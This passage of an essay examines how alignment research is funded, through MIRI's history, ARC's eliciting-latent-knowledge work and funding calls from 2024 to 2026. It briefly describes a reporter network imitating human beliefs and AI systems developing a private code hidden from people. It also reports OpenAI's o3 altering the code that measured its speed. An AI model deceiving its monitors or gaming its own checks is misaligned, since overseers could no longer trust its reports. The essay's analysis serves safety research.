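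Former collaborators tend to blame the organisation. A researcher whom MIRI previously supported still considers the broad goals of agent foundations essential to any serious approach to alignment, and thinks MIRI made important progress on them. But the researcher also described MIRI as a badly organised echo chamber that paid too little attention to earlier research because of hubris. On this account, when MIRI more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that every approach of the same kind was doomed.

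A commenter on Dai's post about Yudkowsky's lasting influence on the field was harsher. He called MIRI uncooperative for keeping its research closed and trusting nobody else to build superintelligence.

An early research associate gave a less hostile account. His work was the basis for one of MIRI's better-known results, on how two programs that can read each other's code might each prove that the other will cooperate. He joined to do mathematics, but found less of it than he had hoped and felt overwhelmed by long email discussions about saving the world. He still loves agent foundations but thinks it has little to do with aligning the AI systems that companies are now building. His account supports both sides, since he was disappointed by the organisation and also doubts that the subject would have helped.

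Secrecy may have made all of this worse, because a small group that has stopped publishing can go a long way in the wrong direction before anyone notices. Christiano had known MIRI for many years and thought he probably understood Soares and Yudkowsky's position better than almost anyone outside MIRI. Yet he said in 2022 that he couldn't tell whether Soares was making a mistake, because the thinking happened in private and outsiders saw only vague intuitions. But outside criticism had not helped MIRI much when it did publish. Soares had repeatedly met people who had read its papers and badly misunderstood their purpose.

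Someone who rejects all these explanations can still object that one organisation is too small a sample. A commenter on the 2024 strategy update guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried to find original approaches to the alignment problem, and that many of them shared similar basic assumptions. Late nineteenth-century physicists, for example, spent decades looking for the ether, the substance they thought carried light, because they all took absolute rest for granted. Progress looked impossible until Einstein dropped that assumption. The commenter therefore wanted more people pursuing very different approaches, and worried that the turn to policy would leave fewer.

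### Ngo and Dai on MIRI's strategy

In 2026 Ngo argued that MIRI had been so far ahead in recognising AI risk that any funder willing to gamble on occasional big successes should have given it more money than it could use. Wei Dai thought this was too kind to MIRI. He pointed out that for years it had planned to build a self-improving "Friendly AI" with a small team that might include only one philosopher. More money from Open Philanthropy in 2016, he said, would have funded an attempt to carry out that plan.

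Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016. Dai said MIRI had stated the plan around 2013 and, as far as he could find, did not clearly retract it until much later. He had also heard from a former employee, some time after 2016, that MIRI was recruiting people for a serious push towards building advanced AI. He acknowledged that by 2016 MIRI was moving towards a more limited system designed for particular tasks. Some of this is second-hand, and other readers doubted it.

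Ngo's better reply was that the plan would fail gracefully, because its first step was to solve agent foundations, and if MIRI couldn't do that, it would never reach the dangerous later steps. MIRI's record mostly supports this. When the 2017 programme disappointed its leaders, MIRI said so publicly and looked for something else to work on. For a funder, this is an advantage of theory over building larger systems and hoping to understand them later.

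Another reader objected that if deep insights about intelligence are as powerful as Ngo claims, they should speed up AI as well as make it safer, which is what MIRI had feared when it stopped publishing. Ngo replied that he had intuitions about why conceptual work mainly helps alignment, but admitted that he still had to explain them. In *What just happened?*, he also doubts that the plan to advance alignment faster than capabilities did much to guide MIRI's decisions.

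If Dai's criticism is correct, MIRI's failure is less informative about the tractability defense. An organisation with poor judgement about strategy may also have poor judgement about which theories to pursue, in which case its failure would be weak evidence of how tractable the problem is.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

ARC concentrated on the problem that Alice gave up on in Wentworth's story, which was how to get the system guarding the vault to report a faked camera feed. Suppose the system contains a network that predicts what the camera will show. Its owners train a second network, the reporter, to look at the first network's internal workings and answer questions such as "is the vault full?" They can train it only on cases where people know the right answer. But a reporter could pass this training either by translating the first network's information about the vault or by working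 out what a person watching the camera would believe and giving that as its answer.

| What happened | What the camera shows | Reporter that translates | Reporter that imitates a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Full vault | "Full" | "Full" |
| Open theft | Empty vault | "Empty" | "Empty" |
| Theft hidden by a photograph | Full vault | "Empty" | "Full" |

The reporters differ only in the last row, where people would give the wrong answer. More training examples of the first two kinds won't help, and people can't provide correct examples of the third kind when they can't detect the trick. Researchers therefore need something other than people's answers to make training produce the reporter that translates.

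ARC worked on this by having one person propose a training method and another try to defeat it. The second person can do this without building anything, by describing an AI system that could plausibly exist and for which the method would produce the wrong reporter. The first person then changes the method or abandons it.

For example, someone might propose rewarding the simplest reporter, since imitating a human mind seems complicated. A critic can answer that the first network may represent the world so differently from people that translating it would be even more complicated, and that it may already contain a good model of people that the reporter could reuse. Someone might then propose rewarding the fastest reporter, since imitating a person's reasoning takes time. But if the first network's model of the world is far more detailed than a person's, translating it could be slower than imitating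 the person. Both proposals fail, but the same counterexamples can be used to test later ones.

This partly solves the difficulty that Open Philanthropy had with MIRI, because the work is conceptual but still fairly legible. Unlike Dewey, a judge of one of these proposals knows exactly which failure the research is meant to prevent, and only has to decide whether a particular story shows that a particular method fails.

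The method has its own biases. People can disagree about whether an imagined system is plausible. A method that fails in the worst imaginable case might work well on the systems companies actually build. And researchers can test a proposal only against the objections that someone thinks of.

### The prize of 2022

In January and February 2022, ARC offered the public prizes of up to $50,000 for proposed solutions to the problem. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. The total of $274,000 was less than 4% of what MIRI spent in 2020.

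Nobody solved the problem. The winners contributed new tricks, and in some cases new ways to defeat old ideas. Several of them suggested training the reporter to be useful to another AI system that can see only the reporter's answers. A reporter that repeats what a person would believe throws away information, so the other system should do better with one that translates. But the two systems might develop a private code, in which the wording of harmless-looking answers carries the extra information in a form people can't read.

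ARC was pleased with the number and quality of the entries, but found that most explored approaches it had already considered. The entrants may have converged because there are only a few sensible ideas and none works, which would support the tractability defense. But they may also have converged because they had all read the same long report on the problem and ARC's thoughts about it, and had about six weeks. Newcomers who spend a few weekends on a problem tend to rediscover the first ideas of the people who posed it.

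The prize counts against the excuse that conceptual work is too hard to evaluate, since a few people judged nearly 200 abstract proposals within weeks. But they could do so because Christiano and his colleagues had already spent a long time turning a vague worry into a definite question, and a prize does not pay for that earlier stage.

### What ARC's theory has produced

ARC then looked for a way to explain a network's behaviour that was less demanding than a mathematical proof. It drew on how mathematicians make educated guesses. For example, near one million, about one number in 14 is prime. If primes were scattered independently, two numbers 2 apart would both be prime about once in 190 tries. But if the first is odd, so is the second, and correcting for this and similar patterns raises the estimate to about once in 145. The estimate is very accurate, although nobody has proved that there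 are infinitely many such pairs. In 2022 ARC proposed looking for a general method of this kind, which would assume that things are unrelated until someone points out a connection.

In the vault example, such a method might reveal why a network expects the camera to show a full vault. Usually the reason is that the vault is full. If the prediction one day has a different cause, perhaps because of a photograph, a monitor could raise the alarm even though the picture looks normal.

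By 2025 ARC had settled on a narrower goal. It wants to estimate how often a network does something by examining the network's structure, and to do this at least as well as random sampling does with the same amount of computing. Random sampling means running the network on many random inputs and counting, so it takes about a billion runs to see a one-in-a-billion behaviour even once. ARC reported faster theoretical progress after adopting this goal. In January 2026 it published a collection of tiny networks as a challenge to other researchers. One of them has 432 adjustable numbers and finds the position of the second-largest number in a list of ten, and ARC could explain only part of how it works.

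That is a long way from a system that might deceive its operators, but it is a more definite result than MIRI's 2017 programme produced, because anyone can download the network and try to do better. ARC has not solved the problem it began with, but four years of work by a small team hardly shows that nobody can.

### Soares and Christiano on the hard part

In July 2022 Soares argued that almost everyone in the field was avoiding what he considered the central difficulty. He expected that an AI system's abilities would at some point spread rapidly to new areas, but its good behaviour would not. He compared this to human evolution. Natural selection shaped people to leave descendants, but once they had culture and technology they invented birth control.

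He discussed several plans through imaginary conversations with their supporters, and warned that he had probably misrepresented some of them. One of the plans he criticised was ARC's. He thought a reporter might keep up with a system while training improved it gradually, then lose track when the system began learning in other ways and inventing its own concepts. The reporter would be like a scientist who had learned to read animals' brains and decoded the visual cortex, and then had to follow a human thinking about abstract mathematics. He complained that the plan was mostly "assuming its way out from under the hard problem".

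Soares was also lukewarm about interpretability. He wanted people to pursue it but thought they were aiming too low. He did praise Wentworth's research on whether different minds form the same concepts, because it would address the real difficulty if it worked, though he doubted it would. He then had his imaginary Wentworth admit to spending most of his time on something else.

ARC had no experiments to show and was working on a problem that Wentworth uses as his example of a hard one, but Soares still thought it was looking in the wrong place. A funder who ignored publications and backed only the hardest problems would have had to choose between ARC and Soares.

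Christiano replied that researchers should find the hardest difficulties they can describe concretely and try to overcome them, without expecting to foresee every problem. He considered several ways a system might gain abilities other than by ordinary training, such as searching internally for good plans or working out better ways to think. He thought some of these posed real problems, but none looked fatal to his approach, and most resembled problems ARC was already working on. He asked Soares for an example of how a system might think that would defeat ARC's ideas, and said the objection as it stood was too vague to use.

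Another researcher objected that Christiano assumed the hard part could be stated. If the difficulty lies in finding the right description, a group that works only on what it can already describe may never reach it. The researcher added that Christiano's approach seemed bound to miss dangers nobody had thought of. Christiano answered that he wanted examples of particular approaches failing for a common reason, and that by "concrete" he did not mean mathematically precise. He said existing approaches failed for much more basic reasons than the one Soares had in mind.

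Christiano's position is better advice for a funder. If nobody can describe a difficulty well enough to say whether a project addresses it, the funder has no way to choose between two applicants who both claim to be working on it. But the prize also shows a drawback of his rule, because ARC could hold a competition only after somebody had made the problem concrete. Soares had written in 2018 that naming a problem precisely is half the battle. He and Christiano agreed that this step matters but disagreed about whether anyone could do it by thinking directly about the vague version of the problem.

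### Telling a hard problem from a neglected one

One failure is weak evidence that the hard problems are intractable. As a hypothetical example, suppose a funder thinks there is a 50% chance that they are tractable. If they are, each independent group has a 10% chance of a breakthrough within ten years, and if they aren't, every group will fail. After one group has gone ten years without a breakthrough, the funder's estimate should fall only from 50% to about 47%.

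| Independent groups that have tried and failed | Chance that the problems are open to attack |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 47% |
| 4 | 40% |
| 20 | 11% |

One failure should hardly change the funder's mind. Twenty failures would be strong evidence for the tractability defense, but only if the groups were independent. If 20 people have tried, but their shared assumptions mean they effectively made four separate attempts, the right figure is 40%. The funder has to discount the number of entries for ARC's prize in the same way.

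The slow progress at MIRI and ARC is therefore consistent with both views. Defenders would expect it if the problems were out of reach, and critics would expect it if at most a few dozen people had tried, many of whom knew each other and some of whom worked in secret. But critics cannot claim that only money was missing, since MIRI had plenty and could not find enough people.

The most useful evidence for separating the two explanations would come from groups that start from different assumptions and publish where they got stuck. If they keep reaching the same obstacle, it is probably real. If each gives up for its own reasons, such as a failed hire or a lost grant, neglect is the better explanation.

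Researchers can also measure progress by the size of the largest ARC network they can fully explain. If that size grows from 432 numbers this year to 10,000 a few years later, they are making progress on the problem. If more people join and the limit doesn't move, defenders of output-based funding will have a stronger case. A sudden improvement that depended on help from more capable AI systems would also support them, because it would suggest that the problem had to wait for those systems.

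Outsiders can't use MIRI's private research as evidence for either side while they don't know what it was. A plain account of what the 2017 programme tried, and where each line of work stopped, would let the next group see whether it was about to repeat that work.

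## Funding calls and portfolios since 2024

In the autumn of 2024, an outsider spent a few hours sorting Open Philanthropy's AI grants by type to see where the money was going, and posted the results on LessWrong as *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*.

### The 2024 portfolio

The analyst counted $28 million in grants for technical safety research that year, 68% of which went to evaluations and benchmarks. An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves, so it usually produces a number that anyone can read. The remaining $9 million or so covered theory, interpretability, robustness, forecasting and field building.

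| Year | Technical safety grants, leaving out evaluations |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $62.1 million |
| 2023 | $43.4 million |
| 2024 (projected) | $10.8 million |

The analyst took the grants that Open Philanthropy listed under risks from advanced AI, excluded those for policy, and sorted the rest by research area, usually from the grant's name alone. The analyst then put the areas into five groups: empirical work, theory, forecasting and evaluation, field building, and other. The analyst warned that there were definitely errors.

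An Open Philanthropy grantmaker replied that most of the analysis was right but disputed some of its conclusions. Many of the evaluation grants came from a single call for evaluation proposals, so the 68% figure partly reflects what Open Philanthropy had asked for. Some 2024 grants were not yet on the website, so the total was a modest underestimate and the comparison with earlier years was unfair. Another reader pointed out that Open Philanthropy paid for a lot of field building from a separate budget, which the analyst's filter had missed.

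The grantmaker also defended evaluations on their merits, arguing that people may put more effort into safeguards if they can see what a model can do and how fast that is changing. The analyst was more cynical, and worried that the world would understand very well how dangerous systems emerge while nobody did anything about them. The grantmaker's argument resembles the credibility defense, since it values research partly for whom it might persuade.

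Other totals for the same year differ widely. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that Open Philanthropy spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives $168 million for technical safety, security and field building combined. The 68% is therefore a share of a fairly small part of the spending, and what that part includes depends on the definition used. It is still reasonable to conclude that most of the money Open Philanthropy labelled as technical research in 2024 went to work with highly visible results.

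### How much theory was there to fund?

Even an exact figure for theory's share of the money would not show that the funder was biased against theory. Suppose a funder gets 200 proposals for experiments and 20 for theory, all equally good, and accepts one in ten of each. An experiment needs a team and computing time and costs $600,000, while a theory grant pays one salary of $150,000. The funder makes 20 experimental grants and two theoretical ones, so theory gets 2.4% of the money even though every applicant had the same chance.

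Detecting bias would require comparing acceptance rates for proposals of similar quality, but a list of grants leaves out the rejections. The best available evidence on the supply of projects is the impression of Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy. Before its 2025 call opened, he wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its spending. But when he and his colleagues looked for opportunities they were missing, they were somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to start.

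That supports the defenders, but researchers decide what to propose partly by guessing what will get funded, so a funder known for backing experiments will see fewer proposals for theory. One critic of Open Philanthropy said that many promising people who would prefer theory were working on things they believed wouldn't matter, because that was where the jobs were. The critic had recently met two who had more or less burned out as a result. Two cases are not much evidence, but the mechanism is plausible, and it means that a funder can't treat a shortage of theory proposals as independent evidence about the field.

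### Open Philanthropy's call of 2025

Early in 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million over five months. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) listed 21 research areas, marked eight as favourites, and warned that proposals in three would face a high bar. It also said that the list leaned toward subjects its evaluators already knew and was not meant to rank the areas by importance.

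Open Philanthropy asked for only 300 words in the first step of the application and encouraged people who had barely thought about these topics to apply. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. A project had to study large language models or offer insights that could plausibly transfer to them, which fits the rival explanation that the funder was betting on a technology. Applicants also had to meet separate conditions for each area, which Open Philanthropy (2025) set out in a long guide.

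Open Philanthropy also invited theoretical work. One of its eight favourite topics was estimating how often a network will do something very rare and very bad by studying its internal structure, which is close to the goal ARC had settled on. It recommended this topic to people with strong theoretical backgrounds. It also wanted theory about why networks trained on one kind of data behave well or badly on another, and how likely training is to produce a system that schemes. Researchers on this second topic had to check that real networks didn't commonly violate their claims. A theorist might reasonably accept this condition, but it excludes mathematics about ideal agents that nobody can connect to an existing system.

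Open Philanthropy set a high bar for three areas: new kinds of neural network that are easier to understand, conceptual work on the risks from powerful AI, and entirely new plans for aligning superintelligence. Many critics would look for the hard problems in the last two. Open Philanthropy's guide says research on the nature of agency has long had an intellectual appeal "out of proportion to its tractability", and that staff "may lack the expertise to distinguish useful proposals from off-target proposals". It advised applicants who could apply in another category to do so.

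Both reasons are familiar defenses of output-based funding, and here the funder itself gives them. The admission about expertise came nearly nine years after the 2016 review of MIRI. In that time, Open Philanthropy could have hired or trained people to judge such work, but it had very few people to spare. From November 2022, only one staff member worked mainly on funding technical research projects.

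Open Philanthropy's own account of the danger makes the high bar harder to defend. It wrote that many current safety techniques would probably fail once AI systems could completely outsmart people, and it was far from confident that any existing technique would still work. It thought a solution would need fundamental research and probably more than straightforward engineering. It therefore agreed with the critics about what was missing, but still discouraged most applicants from proposing entirely new approaches.

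A researcher with a new plan for superintelligence had to show a strong record of progress in a difficult field where feedback is scarce. They also had to explain which dangerous behaviour the plan would prevent and argue that its central problems were tractable, with some chance of real-world testing. Such work requires good judgement without feedback, but that skill is very hard to prove, and newcomers have no record to show.

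For these plans, Open Philanthropy also expected to consider planning grants, which would pay someone for three or six months to write up an idea in full, talk to advisers and find partners. Unlike ARC's prize, a planning grant can pay for the work of making a question definite. But the plan has to be convincing within six months, which is still a short time.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) opened its Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million in funding, and took a different approach to theory. It said it had deliberately chosen research areas that the AI safety community underrates. It grouped them by academic discipline and, according to its *Our priority research areas*, ordered them roughly from most theoretical to most empirical. It argued, for example, that reliable alignment would need formal guarantees as well as experiments, and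 invited specialists in computational complexity, the study of how hard problems are for computers, to look for such guarantees.

UK AISI's demands for visible results were stricter than Open Philanthropy's. In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, it told applicants to list their team's five most relevant previous outputs, such as papers, patents or products, and to say what they would deliver and when. Reviewers scored proposals on relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness and the team's ability to deliver. According to UK AISI's *How to apply* (2025), a useful proposal should have "clear, tangible outputs". Researchers would be paid monthly in arrears, after reporting on agreed milestones, and in advance only in exceptional circumstances. When a project ended, staff would check whether it had achieved all its agreed outcomes.

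| | Open Philanthropy's call | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Money planned at the start | About $40 million | Over £15 million |
| Usual size of grant | $50,000 to $5 million | £50,000 to £1 million |
| First application | 300 words | Up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and 200 on the budget, plus earlier outputs |
| Theory | Two areas, one of them a favourite; high bar for conceptual work | Invited from several disciplines |
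| Work with no early results | Short planning grants for new plans | Milestones agreed in advance |

If the funder agrees, a milestone can be a report on why an approach failed rather than a theorem or a working program, and Alice could have produced such a report. But someone has to negotiate that at the start, and a researcher whose original idea fails in the second month may feel pressure to keep pursuing it because the next payment depends on it. The Alignment Project did much more to invite theory than to tolerate failure.

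The UK AISI call did give outsiders unusual help. It welcomed people new to the subject, and each shortlisted applicant had four weeks to improve the proposal with a research sponsor assigned by the institute. The sponsors did not sit on the panel that judged the final versions. Dewey and Soares had talked past each other for months over MIRI's ideas, so it seems a sensible use of staff time to pay an expert to help an applicant explain the work before anyone scores it. The first stage was much quicker, with applications closing on 10 September and the shortlist planned for a week later.

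UK AISI's call for alignment research projects drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that 101 were shortlisted and 60 won grants, about one application in 13. The British government's February 2026 announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, says the winners are in eight countries. The £27 million total averages about £450,000 a project.

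Several of the awards funded theory that has little to do with benchmarks. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues will apply the economics of rules, incentives and information to AI systems, studying questions such as what a system should remember or forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training procedure whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which they hope will let people predict and steer what kind of system it produces. Ben Van Roy plans a general mathematical model of how training can produce a catastrophically misaligned system, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*.

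These awards count against the claim that no fundable theory exists, at least if the reviewers judged well. They don't show that the theory bears on the hard problems. An economist who applies well-understood tools to AI may still be subject to the streetlight effect, choosing problems whose results other economists can check and journals will publish. The critic who complained that Open Philanthropy neglected theory also complained about funding for academics who don't deeply understand the challenge. The first useful evidence will be what the researchers on these 60 projects report at the end, including whether any admit that they got stuck.

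UK AISI originally said a second round would open in summer 2026. By August, its *The Alignment Project* listed applications as closed and a similar programme that year as unlikely, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. Theorists who had prepared for the second round would have had to look elsewhere, probably to Coefficient Giving, which has a high bar. Coefficient Giving supplied about 70% of the money that the main AI safety funders gave in 2025, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), though many of the figures are guesses.

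### When hours are scarcer than money

Coefficient Giving no longer lacks money. It committed $351 million to technical safety, security and field building in 2025 and was on track to pass $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August. Its technical safety team granted more than $150 million in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*.

In May 2026 a Coefficient Giving staff member argued in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that the main constraint was a shortage of people who could find and vet projects. The staff member wrote that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that if Coefficient Giving hired one fewer, that money would usually go unspent for another year. A former colleague estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide work full-time as AI safety grantmakers, and recalled plausibly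 good enough proposals that were rejected or waited too long because nobody had time to evaluate them.

The shortage of grantmakers matters for the streetlight critique because unfamiliar ideas take longer to judge. A grantmaker who handles $30 million a year in about 1,800 working hours awards nearly $17,000 an hour. Dewey spent about 100 hours reviewing MIRI's agenda. At the 2026 rate, a review of that length would delay about $1.7 million in other grants, more than three times what MIRI received after the review.

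Suppose two researchers each want $200,000. One proposes a new benchmark, which a grantmaker can assess in ten hours. The other has a strange theory about how minds represent goals, which would take 100 hours to understand. If money is the limit, the hours hardly matter and the better project should win. But if the grantmaker's time is the limit, funding the theory means passing up ten projects like the first, so it would have to be worth about ten benchmarks. A funder short of time would therefore end up with a portfolio of work that is quick to understand, even if it had no fondness for papers and no opinion about which problems are easy.

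This explains more of the recent tilt than a preference for publications does, and it would also explain why the biggest portfolio has little non-empirical work, as the critic complained. The same critic thought the gap serious enough that Open Philanthropy's safety grants might be doing more harm than good, partly because outsiders see so much spending and assume that someone is already covering technical research. That claim goes well beyond the evidence. But the gap could widen as budgets grow, because an hour spent on a difficult idea delays more money each year unless hiring keeps pace.

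A commenter who had made grants part-time for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the investor Jaan Tallinn funds, disputed that grantmakers were the constraint. He named five well-known organisations that he thought could each usefully absorb another $10 million. The fund takes on people for a month or two and distributes millions of dollars using common sense. He argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving could do the same, and if it does harm, the fund should stop doing it.

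The staff member replied that a good organisation can still have a funding gap. It may want other donors, its extra plans may fall below Coefficient Giving's standard, or it may be waiting for another review. The staff member added that the new hires would probably spend most of their time working out what the field lacks, designing a project to provide it and recruiting a founder. Coefficient Giving had already closed a call for AI governance proposals to free staff for this.

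That approach depends much less on what applicants have published, so it avoids the usual streetlight critique, but staff can only recruit founders for gaps they can see. Someone whose idea wasn't on a grantmaker's list of gaps used to be able to apply anyway. The examples in the May post all sound useful and are easy to describe to a stranger. They were a scorecard for AI companies, better monitoring of models' written reasoning, ways to verify international agreements, and more specialised auditors.

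Some funders save time by relying on other people's judgement. FAR.AI, a research non-profit that makes grants with $12 million from Open Philanthropy, has considered only researchers nominated by experts with a strong record. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* attributes this to limited capacity to evaluate proposals. A nomination lets a specialist who already understands an odd idea vouch for it in a few minutes, but it doesn't help researchers whom no specialist knows.

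### Paying for people instead of projects

A funder can also judge the researcher once and then leave them alone for years. The best evidence on this comes from *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), in which the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared two groups of successful American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed the first group for five years at a time, let them change direction freely, and was lenient at the first review. The second group had won prestigious early-career prizes but depended on the government's National Institutes of Health, which funded defined projects for shorter periods and was much less forgiving at renewal.

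The economists could not assign scientists to the two systems at random, so they gave more weight to prizewinners who closely resembled the Hughes appointees and compared how each group's output changed after the date of appointment. They estimated that a Hughes appointment raised a scientist's total number of papers by 39% and the number in the top 1% by citations by 96%. Hughes scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. That increase is roughly what one would expect from their higher total output, while the increase in top papers was much larger.

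This is encouraging for critics who want patient funding, but the study included only 73 Hughes scientists, and the institute had picked them because they looked exceptional, perhaps for reasons that the economists' data didn't capture. The institute also gave them generous money and prestige, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from tolerating failure. And the scientists had already proven themselves, unlike many people with new ideas about alignment.

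A bigger problem is that the economists measured success by citations, which are themselves a visible output, and alignment has no equivalent of the clinical trials that eventually correct mistakes in medicine. The study therefore supports giving good researchers longer and freer grants, but it does not show whether they would use the freedom to work on the hard problems. Its approach could also ease the shortage of grantmakers, since reading someone's past work every five years takes less time than assessing each new project.

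### When machines do the scorable work

Open Philanthropy said in its 2025 call that if AI advanced quickly, increasingly powerful assistants might automate progress on the fundamental work it thought alignment needed. It also asked for research on how to hand alignment research to AI systems safely and when people could expect to verify the results. It put this research under conceptual work, one of the three categories with a high bar.

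If cheap machine labour works best where a program can score each attempt, it should change how funders divide their money, though this is an inference that no funder has tested. In the search for the keys, the drunk did best to look under the light three times and then move to the park. Suppose a machine can search under the light for a tenth of the cost but is no use in the dark. By the same formula, he should have it look there six times before he moves on. Those six searches cost a fifth as much as the original three, so he gets to the park sooner and with more money left.

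A funder in that position should buy more scorable research than before, but spend a smaller share of its budget on it. Most of the savings should go to work that machines can't yet score, including turning vague worries into questions with checkable answers. People who can do this would become more valuable, because machines can then work on those questions cheaply. Employers interviewed in 2024 were hardly hiring connectors, the nearest equivalent to such people.

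The inference fails if AI systems turn out to be equally good at conceptual work, or if a high score doesn't mean that the research has made AI safer. The second problem already has precedents. OpenAI's o3 altered the code that measured its speed, and an automated researcher with a flawed test of alignment would have thousands of opportunities to exploit it. Somebody would have to check whether the winning methods made anything safer, which takes the expert judgement that funders are already short of.
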